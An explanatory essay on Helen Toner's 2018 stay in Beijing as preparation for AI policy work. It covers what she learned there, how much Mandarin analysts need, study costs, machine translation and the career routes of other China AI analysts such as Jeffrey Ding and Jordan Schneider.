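# Living in China as preparation for a career in AI policy: Helen Toner's account and comparable routes

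## What Helen Toner did in Beijing and what she learned

Helen Toner is an Australian AI policy researcher who runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. In 2018, before joining CSET, she lived in Beijing for nine months, studying Mandarin and learning about China's AI companies and researchers. She has described the stay in several interviews.

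Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, employed Toner before she went to Beijing and later paid for CSET's launch. The fullest account of her stay is *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), a July 2019 episode of the interview podcast from 80,000 Hours. This non-profit publishes career advice for people who want to do good. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, disclosed at the start that CSET's biggest donor also supported 80,000 Hours. The non-profit was then recommending expertise on China as one of its priority career paths, so it had a stake in her answers, though Wiblin's questions were fairly sceptical.

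People who work on AI policy want to understand China because so much American AI policy responds to what China has done or might do. Officials in Washington decide which chips and chip-making machines companies may sell to China and how freely Chinese students may come to American laboratories, and these decisions rest on beliefs about Chinese firms or the Chinese government. Those beliefs can be mistaken. In the Future of Life Institute's *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, another 2019 podcast, Toner recalled that the Obama administration had published a white paper and a research plan on AI in 2016. She said China's government then decided that it needed a strategy too and issued one the next year. She found it "a little bit farcical" that commentators in Washington then worried that China had an AI strategy and the United States had none.

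Toner told 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that Chinese uses the same term for artificial general intelligence (AI at roughly a human level in all areas) and for general-purpose AI, which is more mundane and simply has many uses. Someone reading an official's speech in translation may not be able to tell which one the official means.

### From Open Philanthropy to CSET

Toner earned degrees in chemical engineering and languages at the University of Melbourne, according to CSET's biography of her. As a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, she advised policymakers and grant-makers on AI policy and strategy. In February 2017 she took part in a two-day workshop in Oxford on how people might misuse AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the report that came out of the workshop a year later, lists her among its 26 authors from 14 institutions.

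She told Wiblin that she then decided to take a break and spend some time in China. She went to Beijing as a research affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI, enrolled in a language programme, sat in on a couple of conferences and talked with people who worked on AI. She had no fixed plan for what came next and described herself as "just in learn and explore mode". While still in Beijing, she heard that a new centre in Washington needed people. She had been interested in AI and national security for a few years, and she called the decision to join obvious.

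CSET started work around the beginning of 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, the funder's largest grant until then. Toner moved to Washington to become CSET's director of strategy. In June 2019 she testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to examine the risks of dealing with China. She began her master's degree in security studies at Georgetown after that. Outside Washington, she is better known for her two years on the board of OpenAI, where in 2023 she was one of four members who voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. She became CSET's interim executive director in 2025 and still held that title when she testified to a Senate committee in April 2026. CSET has since dropped "interim" from her title.

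### Companies, conversation and censorship

When Wiblin asked what she had learned in Beijing, Toner said she had a better sense of how people there regard technology companies and their products, what they tend to talk about or avoid, and how censorship works.

Baidu is her clearest example of the first. In *Misconceptions about China and artificial intelligence*, an April 2019 episode of the podcast Rationally Speaking, she told host Julia Galef that Western writers like to call Baidu the Google of China. Google has withdrawn from the country, and Baidu runs its main search engine. But hardly anyone she came across used Baidu's maps, the company had no equivalent of Gmail or Google Docs, and there were many stories of dysfunction among its managers. Her expectations of Baidu dropped a long way. This kind of knowledge is easy to pick up by living in a place, whereas a person in Washington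 can look up Baidu's revenue but is less likely to notice which map people open on their phones. It is weak evidence about AI, though, because a company with unpopular consumer products can still have good researchers, and the impression dates from 2018.

Toner also described censorship on WeChat, China's most popular messaging app, where a post may disappear without the user noticing and a message to a friend may never arrive. She told the Future of Life Institute that anyone who has spent time in China knows other people are reading their instant messages. She suspected this was a large part of why WeChat had struggled to attract users abroad beyond the Chinese diaspora, and advised Western companies against giving up privacy to keep up with China.

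That advice belonged to a larger argument about data. In 2019, many people in Washington believed that China's large population and weak privacy rules gave it a built-in advantage in AI. Toner thought this conclusion did not follow. Records of what people buy on Taobao, an online marketplace, help a company predict what people will buy there, but they are no use for interpreting satellite images. American companies have users all over the world, and some AI systems need no collected data. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. These are good reasons, but she did not need to live in Beijing to find them. Even her one detail from inside a Chinese company, that Tencent kept its data in separate compartments, came from press reports, so not everything she knew about China by 2019 came from her stay.

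Toner had to be in China to hear what Chinese scientists told her about AI. She had perhaps five substantial conversations with technical people. In similar conversations in the West, researchers usually had some view of how AI would affect society, and those who thought her worries unreasonable often said the real problem was jobs. The Chinese professors she met did not want to discuss the subject. They told her AI would be a good tool that did what its users wanted, and when she asked about risks, they said they had not really thought about them.

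On Rationally Speaking, Toner offered several explanations without choosing among them. People in China may learn early that strong opinions about how society should be run are dangerous. She may have met an unrepresentative few, or they may have preferred to say nothing to a strange foreigner with strange questions. Galef suggested that the Western debate about AI risk had not reached China. Toner was unconvinced, because Western researchers had held opinions on AI and society before that debate became widespread. Five conversations are too few to show which explanation is right. If the professors did not trust her, that is a problem for the idea of learning by living in a place, because nine months may be enough time to meet people but not enough for them to speak freely.

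She got further with friends. Two were machine learning students at Tsinghua University, one of China's most prestigious, and she asked where they hoped to intern that summer. Both thought American companies were by far the best places, so they expected to be turned down and end up elsewhere. Toner told this story to explain why she thought the competition for AI talent was America's to lose. Two students are only an illustration, but her testimony to the commission also included a chart of where patent-holding inventors move, which showed a net gain of around 190,000 people for the United States and a net loss of around 50,000 for China. She pointed out that inventors are not the same group as AI researchers, but guessed that a chart of AI researchers would look similar.

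### Races and the Party's priorities

People in Washington talked constantly about an AI arms race with China, but Toner told Wiblin and Harris that in Beijing there was very little discussion of arms races or AI races, and much more about how to profit from a great opportunity. She said this was true "at least in the public messaging", from which it is hard to infer motives. But when asked whether China's government was making a huge push to lead the world in machine learning research, she said yes, and that its efforts were more serious and concerted than those of the United States.

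The observation is therefore about how people frame the subject. It is useful because an American official who assumes that the other side also thinks it is in a race may misread a plan for economic growth as a plan for supremacy. It would be rash to conclude much more from it, since government planners do not necessarily share their reasoning with a foreign student of Mandarin.

Toner's other large claim was that Americans underestimate how far the Chinese Communist Party treats stability and control at home as its main goal. She thought this was because they have in mind the Soviet Union, which wanted to spread its ideology across the world. Two opposite conclusions can follow: that a government so concerned with controlling its population will build surveillance tools that also serve it abroad, or that control at home will take up so much attention and money that less remains for international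 aims. Toner found the second more logical but allowed that either could be right. When Wiblin suggested that the two countries therefore had little to quarrel about, she disagreed, citing Taiwan and the South China Sea. She said all this in answer to a question about what people get wrong about China, and did not trace it to anything she saw in Beijing. It seems more like a judgement formed from several years of reading, which the stay may have strengthened.

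The last item on Toner's list was learning who the China watchers were, the people who follow and write about Chinese politics and technology, and which of them she found thoughtful. This may have stayed useful the longest, because impressions of companies go out of date within a few years, and someone who knows whom to read can keep updating them. It also depended least on living in Beijing. She followed most of these people on Twitter, and they were scattered across China, the West and, for reasons she could only guess at, Vietnam and Thailand.

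### How much nine months can teach

Toner told Wiblin that she felt "in no way qualified" to call herself an expert on China. She thought a stay of that length gives a person a fairly poor sense of how things work there, though she hoped it was "better than nothing". Her Mandarin let her follow the gist of a conversation at a conference and contribute something basic. Some of what she passed on in 2019 was second-hand. When she explained to Galef that academics in China face different incentives to publish, her example was a Shanghai professor whose salary depended on the number of papers from his laboratory. She had heard about him from her partner, a chemistry student who was spending a month there.

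Still, she thought the stay helped her in Washington. Wiblin asked whether even an amateur's understanding of China helped a career in government circles. "The cynical answer is yes," she said, and agreed when he suggested that everyone else knew even less. She compared it with machine learning, where she rated herself an advanced beginner but often knew more than most other people in the room.

Limited knowledge of China can still be useful among people who know less. Toner told Rationally Speaking that officials in Washington have very little time for a great many issues, and that simple versions of ideas get stuck in people's heads there. Someone who can say that Baidu is not much like Google, or that the argument about data skips a step, is useful there without being an expert. The risk is that listeners who know less than an advanced beginner cannot tell when the advanced beginner is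 wrong, so a great deal depends on the speaker's caution.

CSET now has a translation team and senior researchers who specialise in China, and Toner said in 2025 that people throughout its staff had expertise on the country. A newcomer with nine months in Beijing would know less about China than most people at many of its meetings.

### Whether the stay led to the job

Toner got a job at CSET, a new centre concerned largely with China and AI, within a year of going to Beijing, but there is little evidence beyond the timing that her stay led to the job. She said only that she learned of the opening while she was in China. Before she left, she had worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy and put her name to a prominent report. After she left, Open Philanthropy made its largest grant ever to CSET. With that record, she might well have heard about CSET and received the same offer without going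 to China.

She also did not mention Beijing when she explained how CSET came about. She credited demand in Washington for sound analysis of AI, Georgetown's readiness to house the centre, and its first executive director, Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the agency that funds new technology for American intelligence services. Jordan Schneider, founder of the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, gives Matheny even more credit. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, an interview from late 2025, he told her that the centre existed only because its funders trusted Matheny enough for him to persuade them that China's progress in AI mattered. Schneider had spent years making a similar case without success.

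Her stay in Beijing may have helped in smaller ways. CSET's first projects dealt mainly with competition between the United States and China, because policymakers were asking about it, and a director of strategy who had just lived in Beijing was clearly useful. Within about six months of CSET's opening, she was answering a commission's questions about Chinese AI. It is hard to tell how much Beijing helped even with that, because she said she took her answers from her colleagues' draft reports while preparing her testimony. Most likely, her earlier work put the job within reach, and Beijing made her better at it and perhaps more credible when she spoke about China. Someone without that earlier work, or without former colleagues who are about to fund a think tank, has little reason to expect a job offer halfway through a language course.

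### Shanghai in 2025

Toner did not go back to China for years. She told ChinaTalk that her application for American permanent residence, the pandemic and the birth of her children had kept her away. She returned in 2025, spending five days in Shanghai for the World AI Conference. She said it was gigantic, with a huge stage and flashing lights. Robots walked among the visitors, which she thought no organiser could get away with in the United States, and children petted the small four-legged ones. As far as she knew, nobody recognised her.

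These are a visitor's impressions, and nothing she reported from the five days resembles what she had learned about Baidu by living in Beijing. When Schneider asked about dialogue between the two countries, she described a recent discussion whose Chinese organisers disagreed about what it should cover. Some wanted to talk only about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and others wanted to include broader questions of development. She did not say that this discussion took place in Shanghai, and its organisers were not the professors she had questioned in 2018. But those professors had told her they had not thought about the risks of AI, and seven years later she was listening to Chinese participants argue over which risks to put on the agenda.

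## How living in China builds Mandarin, and how much an analyst needs

Toner taught herself Chinese for two or three years before she moved to Beijing. She told Wiblin and Harris that she arrived with a decent vocabulary in theory but very little practice speaking with people. In conversation, she wanted to pause the other person for a minute to think about what they had said, then take another minute to prepare her answer. This difficulty began to ease after a month or two. She studied 20 hours a week, and by the end she could manage most basic everyday conversations and get her meaning across on many subjects. She could follow the gist at conferences but could not have given a talk.

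So her speed improved first. Someone who studies alone can take time to replay a recording or look up a word. In Beijing, people were waiting for her to answer, both in and outside class, and she already knew enough words to benefit from the practice.

Toner therefore advised people to learn the basics at home, because otherwise they spend their time in the country learning to say hello and goodbye, which they could have done anywhere. Wiblin suspected that about 90% of people who take up a language drop it before they get any use from it. Toner suggested that before starting, people ask whether they are likely, in the next few years, to spend at least six months where the language is spoken, and ideally longer. She thought that people who study only in a classroom tend to end up with stock phrases. If Chinese had been her main aim, she would have stayed for at least two years.

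The test suits people who want to speak Mandarin, but it is less convincing for those who mainly want to read it, because they can practise reading Chinese policy documents in Washington.

### Counting the hours

Toner's 20 hours a week for nine months add up to at most about 780 hours, and less if the semesters included holidays. The Foreign Service Institute, the State Department's school for diplomats, allows 2,200 class hours over 88 weeks for Mandarin, compared with 24 weeks for Spanish. Its target is level 3, which it calls professional working proficiency, in both speaking and reading on the US government's scale from 0 to 5. Toner's total is at most a little over a third of the institute's 2,200 hours. To match that at 20 hours a week, she would have needed 110 weeks, or slightly more than two years, which is close to the stay she said she would have wanted.

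The comparison is rough. It undercounts Toner's hours by leaving out her earlier study, and even half an hour a day for two and a half years would add about 450 hours. It also leaves out conversation outside lessons, which is the main reason to learn a language in the country where it is spoken. But it undercounts the diplomats' hours too, because the 2,200 hours cover only time in class. Sawyer and Conners (2022), in an article on the institute's language school, put training at eight hours a day, which comes to about 3,500 hours over 88 five-day weeks, so the diplomats presumably do a lot of work outside class. Toner did not say whether her 20 hours included homework. The institute also stresses that its figures are averages and that natural ability and experience with other languages make a difference, and Toner already had a diploma in languages.

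She gave no test result, so her level can be judged only from her own description. In 2008 the Council of American Ambassadors' *American Diplomacy and the Foreign Language Challenge* estimated that the average language graduate of an American university would test at 1+ or 2 on the same scale. She described managing basic conversation on many subjects but having trouble in professional settings, which sounds like somewhere in that range.

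### Studying faster

Benjamin Todd and Brian Tse gave a more hopeful estimate in 2018, in the 80,000 Hours career profile now titled *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*. They thought that someone who studies effectively and full-time can hold a conversation in Chinese after 6 to 18 months. Business-level written Chinese takes at least several years of hard study, because formal Chinese differs a good deal from the spoken language. Todd and Tse were much less sure that reaching this level was worth the time.

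Todd had studied in Beijing and Dalian for three months, and he thought most classroom teaching was inefficient. He lived in China, tried to speak nothing but Chinese, and spent as much time as possible in one-to-one conversation. A student alone with a tutor speaks for half of each hour, compared with a few minutes in a group of fifteen, and hears corrections to their own mistakes. For vocabulary he used spaced repetition, in which an app such as Anki shows a word again after a day, then several days, then weeks, and returns to short gaps whenever the learner forgets it. He chose the most common words and the ones he kept needing, rather than those in a textbook.

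Todd said that he learned two to three times faster than is typical this way and that he had seen others do the same. He reported no test scores, and people who design their own study methods are probably better than average at languages. Neither he nor Toner could compare themselves with someone who had put in the same hours at home. Still, the advice on conversation fits what Toner found hardest when she arrived. Jordan Schneider gives blunter advice in ChinaTalk's *Policy*, a career guide he revised in 2025. He tells readers not to waste time in group classes and not to learn to write characters by hand.

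Speaking only Chinese all day, as the method requires, would have been awkward for Toner, because discussing the risks of AI with professors takes very good Chinese and hers never reached that level. Someone who goes to Beijing to learn about AI as well as the language has to give up some immersion.

### Courses and costs

Toner took the simplest kind of course, a university language programme that enrols students one semester at a time. It had basically no entry requirements, and a student who paid about $2,000 a semester could get a visa and, she thought, stay for as many semesters as they liked. According to 80,000 Hours, these courses typically fill three hours each morning and leave the afternoon for homework, tutors and friends. The free afternoons also leave time for AI conferences. Todd and Tse suggested starting at a prestigious university such as Peking University, or at the Beijing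 Language and Culture University, which specialises in teaching foreigners, and later switching entirely to private lessons.

Intensive programmes ask students to pledge to speak only Chinese throughout the course. Todd and Tse named CET, IUP, ACC and Middlebury as the leaders. Classes are smaller and students generally learn faster, but the fees are higher and employers are less impressed by the programmes' names than by a famous university's. Middlebury, an American college whose programme Toner had also heard good things about, lets students follow her rule by finishing the basics under a pledge in the United States before paying for a stay in Beijing.

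Taiwan is the usual alternative to the mainland. Schneider recommended it in 2022, when China's pandemic controls kept most students out, and again in 2025, because it is fairly easy to get into and offers many scholarships. It is a good place to learn Mandarin, although students there normally learn traditional characters and mainland documents use simplified ones. Living there is a poor way to learn about mainland attitudes, such as what people in Beijing think of Baidu.

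The table gives a rough nine-month budget based on Todd and Tse's 2018 prices. They put tuition at $300 to $500 a month and living costs at about $1,200 a month in Beijing or Shanghai, or $600 to $650 in a city such as Xi'an, Chongqing or Wuhan. The table also includes five hours of tutoring a week at their price of $10 an hour.

| Nine months, at 2018 prices | Beijing or Shanghai | A cheaper city |
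|---|---|---|
| University language course | $2,700–4,500 | $2,700–4,500 |
| Living costs | $10,800 | $5,400–5,850 |
| Private tutor | $1,950 | $1,950 |
| Total | $15,450–17,250 | $10,050–12,300 |

Toner's two semesters at about $2,000 each would fall within the range for tuition. Flights, insurance and visa fees are extra. Rents and tuition may have changed a lot since 2018, so a university's current fee list is a better starting point for a budget now. Online tutors, at least, have not become more expensive; Schneider still quoted $10 an hour in 2025.

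For someone with a job, lost pay matters more than any of this. CSET offered new research analysts $72,000 to $80,000 a year in 2026, so nine months away from that job would cost at least $54,000 before tax.

### Whether machine translation is enough

Schneider's advice on the language has shifted. The 2022 version of his guide, ChinaTalk's *China Policy*, told readers to "Get really good at Chinese". In 2025 he still wanted them to learn it, but he conceded that AI-assisted translation had become really good and would only improve. He therefore thought that reaching a roughly intermediate level (4 or 5 on the HSK, the standard Chinese test for non-native speakers) now helped an analyst less. He still saw value in fluency and long familiarity with the country, because they help an analyst know where to look and give "a nose for what is and isn't real". He also advised spending more than a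 semester in China or Taiwan.

If Schneider is right, a stay like Toner's looks less attractive than it did in 2018, since nine months of study after some preparation probably leads to about the level of Mandarin he now values less. His own guide gives a reason for caution, though. He warns that nearly everyone in the field advises newcomers to do what they did, and that everyone thinks their own level of Chinese is the minimum for writing credibly about China. Schneider himself spent about three years working hard at the language.

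*A tale of two 'contexts'* (Gao and Wang, 2026) compared how ChatGPT-4o and human interpreters translated pronouns, cultural metaphors, and modal verbs such as "must" and "should" in Chinese speeches to the United Nations General Assembly from 2008 to 2023. The interpreters tended to strengthen the speaker's ideological position in English, while the model translated more literally and weakened the words that marked that position. The model did so even though its prompts included the speaker's job title, the year and the political background, as The Star reported in *Are AI translators ready to replace humans?* (2026). Its wording was blander and made it harder to see who was responsible for what.

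This is a problem for an analyst, who may need to know whether an official said that companies must do something or only that they should. But the study used a model from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced it. It also treated the interpreters' versions as the standard. An interpreter at the United Nations tries to make a speech affect its audience, whereas an analyst may prefer a literal version to one that amplifies the message. The results show that the two kinds of translation differ, but not that the machine's is worse for research.

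Stefan Messingschlager, a historian of modern China, doubts that language is the main difficulty. In *Lost in translation*, he points out that Western governments have many Mandarin speakers as well as AI translators and still misread Beijing. His example is "common prosperity", the slogan of a campaign that Xi Jinping launched in 2021. Western commentators took it for a return to Maoism, although Chinese officials stressed that it did not mean egalitarianism or robbing the rich. Messingschlager blames algorithms for flattening political meaning, but his example does not quite support him, because a machine could have translated the officials' explanations well if someone had thought to look for them. The example better fits Schneider's point about knowing where to look, and people can acquire some of that knowledge by reading widely in translation.

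Many people now combine the two. The newsletter Sinocism labelled its English version of Li's *Strengthening Translation Capacity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from a Chinese academic newspaper, as translated by ChatGPT and edited by Sinocism. An editor doing this needs enough Chinese to check a doubtful sentence against the original, which is much less than they would need to translate the whole article. That is also enough to spot an ambiguous term that a smooth English version would hide, such as the one for general AI that Toner pointed out.

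### What employers ask for

Job adverts suggest that intermediate Chinese still has some value. *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*, a 2026 advert from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), offers two kinds of research post. The strategy post requires no Mandarin. The other involves following Chinese AI through published sources and requires strong Mandarin, for which the advert gives HSK 4 or above as an example. Applicants have to show that they can read Chinese policy documents, but IAPS expects even strong candidates to understand them only partly without a dictionary or machine translation. So at least one employer wants the level that Schneider thinks has lost value, and assumes that its staff will also use translation software.

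Other employers expect better Chinese. The *Policy Analyst, Technology and Science* (2025) listing from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, before which Toner testified in 2019, requires professional proficiency and the ability to do original research from Chinese sources. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a large Washington think tank, wanted a junior member of its China programme to analyse Chinese documents and handle emails in Chinese, according to its *Program Coordinator & Research Assistant OR Program Manager & Research Associate* (2026). The research firm Rhodium Group has asked for people who can quickly read newspapers and policy documents in Chinese and pick out the nuance. Nine months of mostly spoken Chinese would not be enough for these jobs, given how long Todd and Tse thought the written language takes to learn.

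By contrast, CSET, where Toner works, does not list Chinese among the required or preferred skills in its 2026 advert for research analysts, although Chinese frontier AI is one of the topics they may cover. The advert does list a statistical programming language such as Python or R. CSET's analysts can work without Chinese because they can ask one of its translators what a phrase means. A handful of adverts cannot show how much people use Chinese once they have the job, and some employers may ask for it out of habit. But the adverts do suggest that someone who wants to work on AI policy in general, with China as one topic among several, may get further by spending months on statistics instead of Chinese.

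Almost all of these requirements concern reading, but the main thing Toner gained from living in Beijing was conversation, where machine translation has made less difference. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026) argues that armies still need linguists. It accepts that AI is good enough for low-stakes work on documents but says it is much weaker with speech, citing a fall in the recognition of Mandarin tones from about 95% for single tones to 80% in continuous speech. That figure doesn't measure how often whole sentences come out wrong, and a researcher in Beijing can ask someone to repeat themselves more safely than a soldier can.

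The article's point about trust carries over better. It describes trials in Nepal in which an older translation device hindered people's interactions by removing human contact. In 2018, Todd and Tse gave a similar reason for learning Chinese, even though they already expected translation apps to keep improving. They said it helps a foreigner make friends and shows interest in the country. The Chinese professors who told Toner they had not thought about the risks of AI would probably not have said more if she had used a translation app. An analyst would most likely need much better Chinese than Toner had after nine months to get past polite answers.

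## Routes other China AI analysts have taken

Jeffrey Ding, an analyst of Chinese AI, learned most of his Chinese in Iowa. He moved there from Shanghai when he was three, and his parents sent him to Chinese school for three hours every weekend. He later majored in Chinese at the University of Iowa, as he recalled in McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*. When Wiblin and Harris (2020) asked him how much time he had spent in China, in *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, he mentioned a semester at Peking University, a couple of internships, occasional research trips, and visits to his grandparents every two or three years.

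### Reading from abroad

Ding was taking a master's degree at Oxford when the Center for the Governance of AI, Toner's host institution while she was in Beijing, advertised for interns, preferably ones who knew Chinese. He got the post despite having no technical training and began a report on China's AI development. While researching it, he found a 500-page book on AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and a government-affiliated think tank. He translated parts of it and emailed them to colleagues, who liked them, and the emails grew into ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translations. By 2020, about 60% of what he read on Chinese AI was in Mandarin.

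Ding learned things from reading that Toner could not have learned from a handful of conversations. He wrote *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) partly to correct the belief that nobody in China discussed AI safety or ethics, and his evidence included a book from Tencent's research institute. The professors Toner questioned that year told her they had not thought about the risks. A company's researchers may write about safety while professors ignore it, so someone who had met only the professors would have misjudged what people in China were publishing. Ding also translated reports on a survey of thousands of Chinese adults, the great majority of whom opposed the sharing of facial data.

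However, a reader abroad sees only what someone was willing to publish. Ding himself said that foreign correspondents in China get stories that the country's censored media do not carry.

Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military and new technology, has also done important work using documents. She was following China's policy plans for 2016 to 2020 when the government published its AI plan, only in Chinese, in July 2017. She and a few others organised an English translation. Two years later, she told the Future of Life Institute that, as far as she could tell, the Chinese government had still not produced one. Because she had read similar plans, she could see that the call for China to lead the world in AI was normal for such plans. She also noticed that its writers considered China well behind the United States in some respects. Someone who knew only the headline goal could easily have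 missed both points.

Kania also lived in Beijing, on a Boren scholarship, a US government award for language study abroad. CSET, where she was a research fellow in 2019, also lists earlier jobs at the Department of Defense, a cybersecurity company and the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy. She has since completed a doctorate at Harvard. *Elsa B. Kania*, her profile at the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists her as an adjunct senior fellow there and a 2026 research fellow at West Point's Modern War Institute.

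Anyone who reads Chinese can start this route at home and show the results to employers. Ding thought the ChinAI model would work for almost any subject, and suggested Chinese research on international relations or cybersecurity. But when Wiblin asked whether there were now too many newsletters, Ding said they might be reaching that point.

### A master's degree in Beijing

Jordan Schneider took a more conventional route. He studied history at Yale, then economics at Peking University's Yenching Academy, a master's programme for Chinese and foreign students that he finished in 2019. A biography from the Foreign Policy Research Institute lists jobs at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, the hedge fund Bridgewater, and two research firms, Eurasia Group and Rhodium Group. He is best known for ChinaTalk, which had about 50,000 free subscribers by 2025.

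The other prestigious programme is the Schwarzman Scholarship at Tsinghua University. Like Yenching, it is extremely competitive, and 80,000 Hours suggested in 2018 that applicants to either programme need strong grades and some impressive achievement outside their studies. 80,000 Hours also thought Yenching offered more humanities courses and engaged more with Chinese literature. Toner had co-written an article recommending Schwarzman, but she told Wiblin and Harris in 2019 that the programme was known for being "a little bit insular". She advised its students to make a real effort to meet people outside the college.

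Unlike a language semester, which is open to almost anyone who can pay, these programmes offer a degree and ambitious Chinese classmates. The degree matters because, according to Schneider, people with only a first degree struggle to compete for entry-level policy jobs. The classmates may be more useful for learning about China. A 2026 episode of the podcast *New China Literacy* with Blake Kravitz, an American in the first year of a two-year master's at Yenching, covers how Chinese students ask about Taiwan and Xinjiang over canteen meals.

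Zoe Jordan, another Yenching graduate, said in China Focus' *US-China Misperception and Educational Exchange* that the programme had drawbacks but was a natural continuation of her first degree. She thought that people who want to do China studies need experience of the region, and that many people in Washington had only read about it.

### Journalism and company work

Matt Sheehan stayed much longer. He writes in *About Matt* that he lived in China from 2010 to 2016 and became the first China correspondent for the World Post, an online publication. Hardly any of the reporting he now calls his favourite is about technology. He spent 39 hours travelling with workers going home for the Lunar New Year, wrote about a villager whom police had tortured into confessing to murder, and asked a politically charged question at the premier's annual press conference.

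He began working on AI later. He led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank in the United States. He is now a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he has traced how officials turned worries about face-swapping apps into some of the world's first binding rules on AI. Years of asking people how things worked probably helped him with this, although he does not say so.

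Journalism gives foreigners an excuse to ask questions and takes them to places that a student in Beijing has little reason to visit. A ChinaTalk reader who had spent 20 years in China, about 15 of them as a salaried journalist, warned that language courses and fellowships mostly bring people into contact with other foreigners and internationally minded young Chinese. The reader recommended teaching English instead. But Sheehan's kind of reporting career was irregular even at the time. Robinson calls him a "tourist online journalist" in *The Rich Robinson Show* and notes that China had not granted journalist visas to online publications. Newcomers can now also start reporting on Chinese AI from outside the country. One of ChinaTalk's own writers came through Tarbell, a journalism fellowship, after assuming that the chance had gone.

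There is less evidence about working for a company. Schneider worked at Kuaishou, and the expert whom 80,000 Hours commissioned to research Chinese careers in 2018 had worked for a bank in Hong Kong and an AI startup in Beijing. In principle, employees can see how a company makes decisions and handles its data, but they may not be free to publish what they see.

### Comparing the careers

| Analyst | In China | Chinese | Known for | Later posts |
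|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Ding | Semester at Peking University, internships, family visits | Learned as a child; majored in it | ChinAI; *Deciphering China's AI Dream* | Oxford, then a Stanford fellowship |
| Jordan Schneider | Master's at Yenching, finished 2019 | Studied hardest from 2017 to 2020 | ChinaTalk | Rhodium Group; runs ChinaTalk |
| Matt Sheehan | Journalist, 2010–2016 | Reads, writes and speaks it | *The Transpacific Experiment*; research on AI rules | MacroPolo, then Carnegie |
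| Elsa Kania | Boren scholar in Beijing | Professional proficiency | Research on China's military and AI | CSET, CNAS, West Point |

All four have studied or worked in China and know Chinese well, but this does not show that time in China helps people get such jobs, because the table includes only people who succeeded. To find out, one would also need to know how many people went and found no such job, and how many stayed at home and did or did not find one. Nobody seems to have collected these figures.

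The four had other advantages. Ding was a Rhodes Scholar, Schneider went to Yale, and Kania graduated from Harvard with highest honours, so they would probably have found good jobs without China. Ding, Kania and Sheehan could already read Chinese when the 2017 plan made Washington anxious about Chinese AI, and someone who starts now cannot repeat that timing. Ding described his path as a run of "random lucky opportunities" and doubted that others could follow it.

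80,000 Hours seems to have expected many people to drop out. In 2018 it wanted the effective altruism community, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, to have at least ten people with good knowledge of China. It thought 30 or more might reasonably try the path to reach that number. The ones who gave up are less likely to appear on podcasts. Schneider says in ChinaTalk's revised guide that people who are miserable in the field tell newcomers not to do what they did, but a newcomer who writes only to successful analysts will not hear from them.

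### What makes research on China good

A few members of an online group concerned with China and global problems interviewed fifteen researchers about how to study the country well. Twelve worked at universities and three at think tanks, mostly in the Netherlands, Denmark and Britain, and their subjects ranged from law and history to foreign policy. The interviewers found most of them through their own contacts and universities, and said they had picked out the answers they found interesting. The results are therefore the opinions of experienced people, few of whom worked on AI, and another fifteen researchers might have answered differently.

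Nearly all the interviewees thought Chinese was important, but they disagreed about how much a researcher needs. Some thought researchers should be able to follow professional conversations, while one thought advanced Chinese was unnecessary. A useful distinction was between learning what scholars already know, which is possible from English sources, and adding anything new, which almost always requires Chinese. One interviewee, who advised politicians, relied mainly on other people's research and concentrated on what the politicians did not understand. Much AI policy work also relies on existing research.

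Several analysts recommended living in China and building a network there, though building one can take a long time. One spent the first six months of a year's fieldwork trying to reach the right people and completed no interviews in that time. Toner's handful of conversations was a reasonable result by comparison.

They warned most about treating China as a single actor whose every decision comes from Xi Jinping. Ding made the same point about AI, noting that companies and local governments had their own plans before the central government published one. His examples included Hefei, an inland city whose government has helped build a cluster of speech-recognition companies. Living in Beijing does not prevent this mistake, because the central government is most visible there. Someone in Iowa reading local documents from Hefei might learn more about the city than someone living in Beijing.

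The interviewees also described a trade-off between learning about China and training in research methods. One felt less well trained in methods than colleagues who had started with a discipline such as anthropology, because learning China's language, history and politics takes so long. Those colleagues, however, may apply sophisticated methods to a stereotyped view of China.

### Whether to specialise in China

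When 80,000 Hours made "China specialists" a priority path in 2018, Toner objected to the name because it suggested that knowing about China was enough to make a career. She conceded that some jobs are entirely about understanding China, but thought people should also specialise in a particular angle, such as Chinese politics, the economy or military policy.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because 80,000 Hours had asked for people who knew about both China and a global problem, and it imagined that four of the first ten would work on AI. But the broad name did cause problems. Wiblin told Ding that some readers had taken up the idea and then struggled to work out what to do, and he said it was a failing of 80,000 Hours not to have given them more concrete suggestions.

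Ding largely agreed with Toner. He said that a China specialist also has to know about the United States, Russia and Southeast Asia and read the general literature on their subject. Although he once worked for Hong Kong's legislature, he had stayed out of the debate over Hong Kong because he could not cover everything.

One of his own mistakes supports the case for having an angle. His 2018 report included an index that put China's AI capabilities at about half of America's, and it used the number of mobile phone users as a rough measure of each country's data. He later decided this was a poor approximation, since the number of phone users does little to predict which country will build better driverless cars. Knowing more about AI might have prevented the error in a way that better Chinese would not have.

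Schneider calls China generalists "a dying breed" and tells readers to add another skill, such as data science or energy policy. Gerard DiPippo, a former CIA analyst who contributed to Schneider's guide, had the impression that the agency wants expertise in economics or technology more than regional expertise, partly because people can learn about a region on the job. This is a strong argument for choosing a subject, but it leaves open whether to learn the subject or the region first. Sheehan spent six years as a general reporter before he concentrated on technology, whereas Toner worked on AI policy before she went to Beijing.

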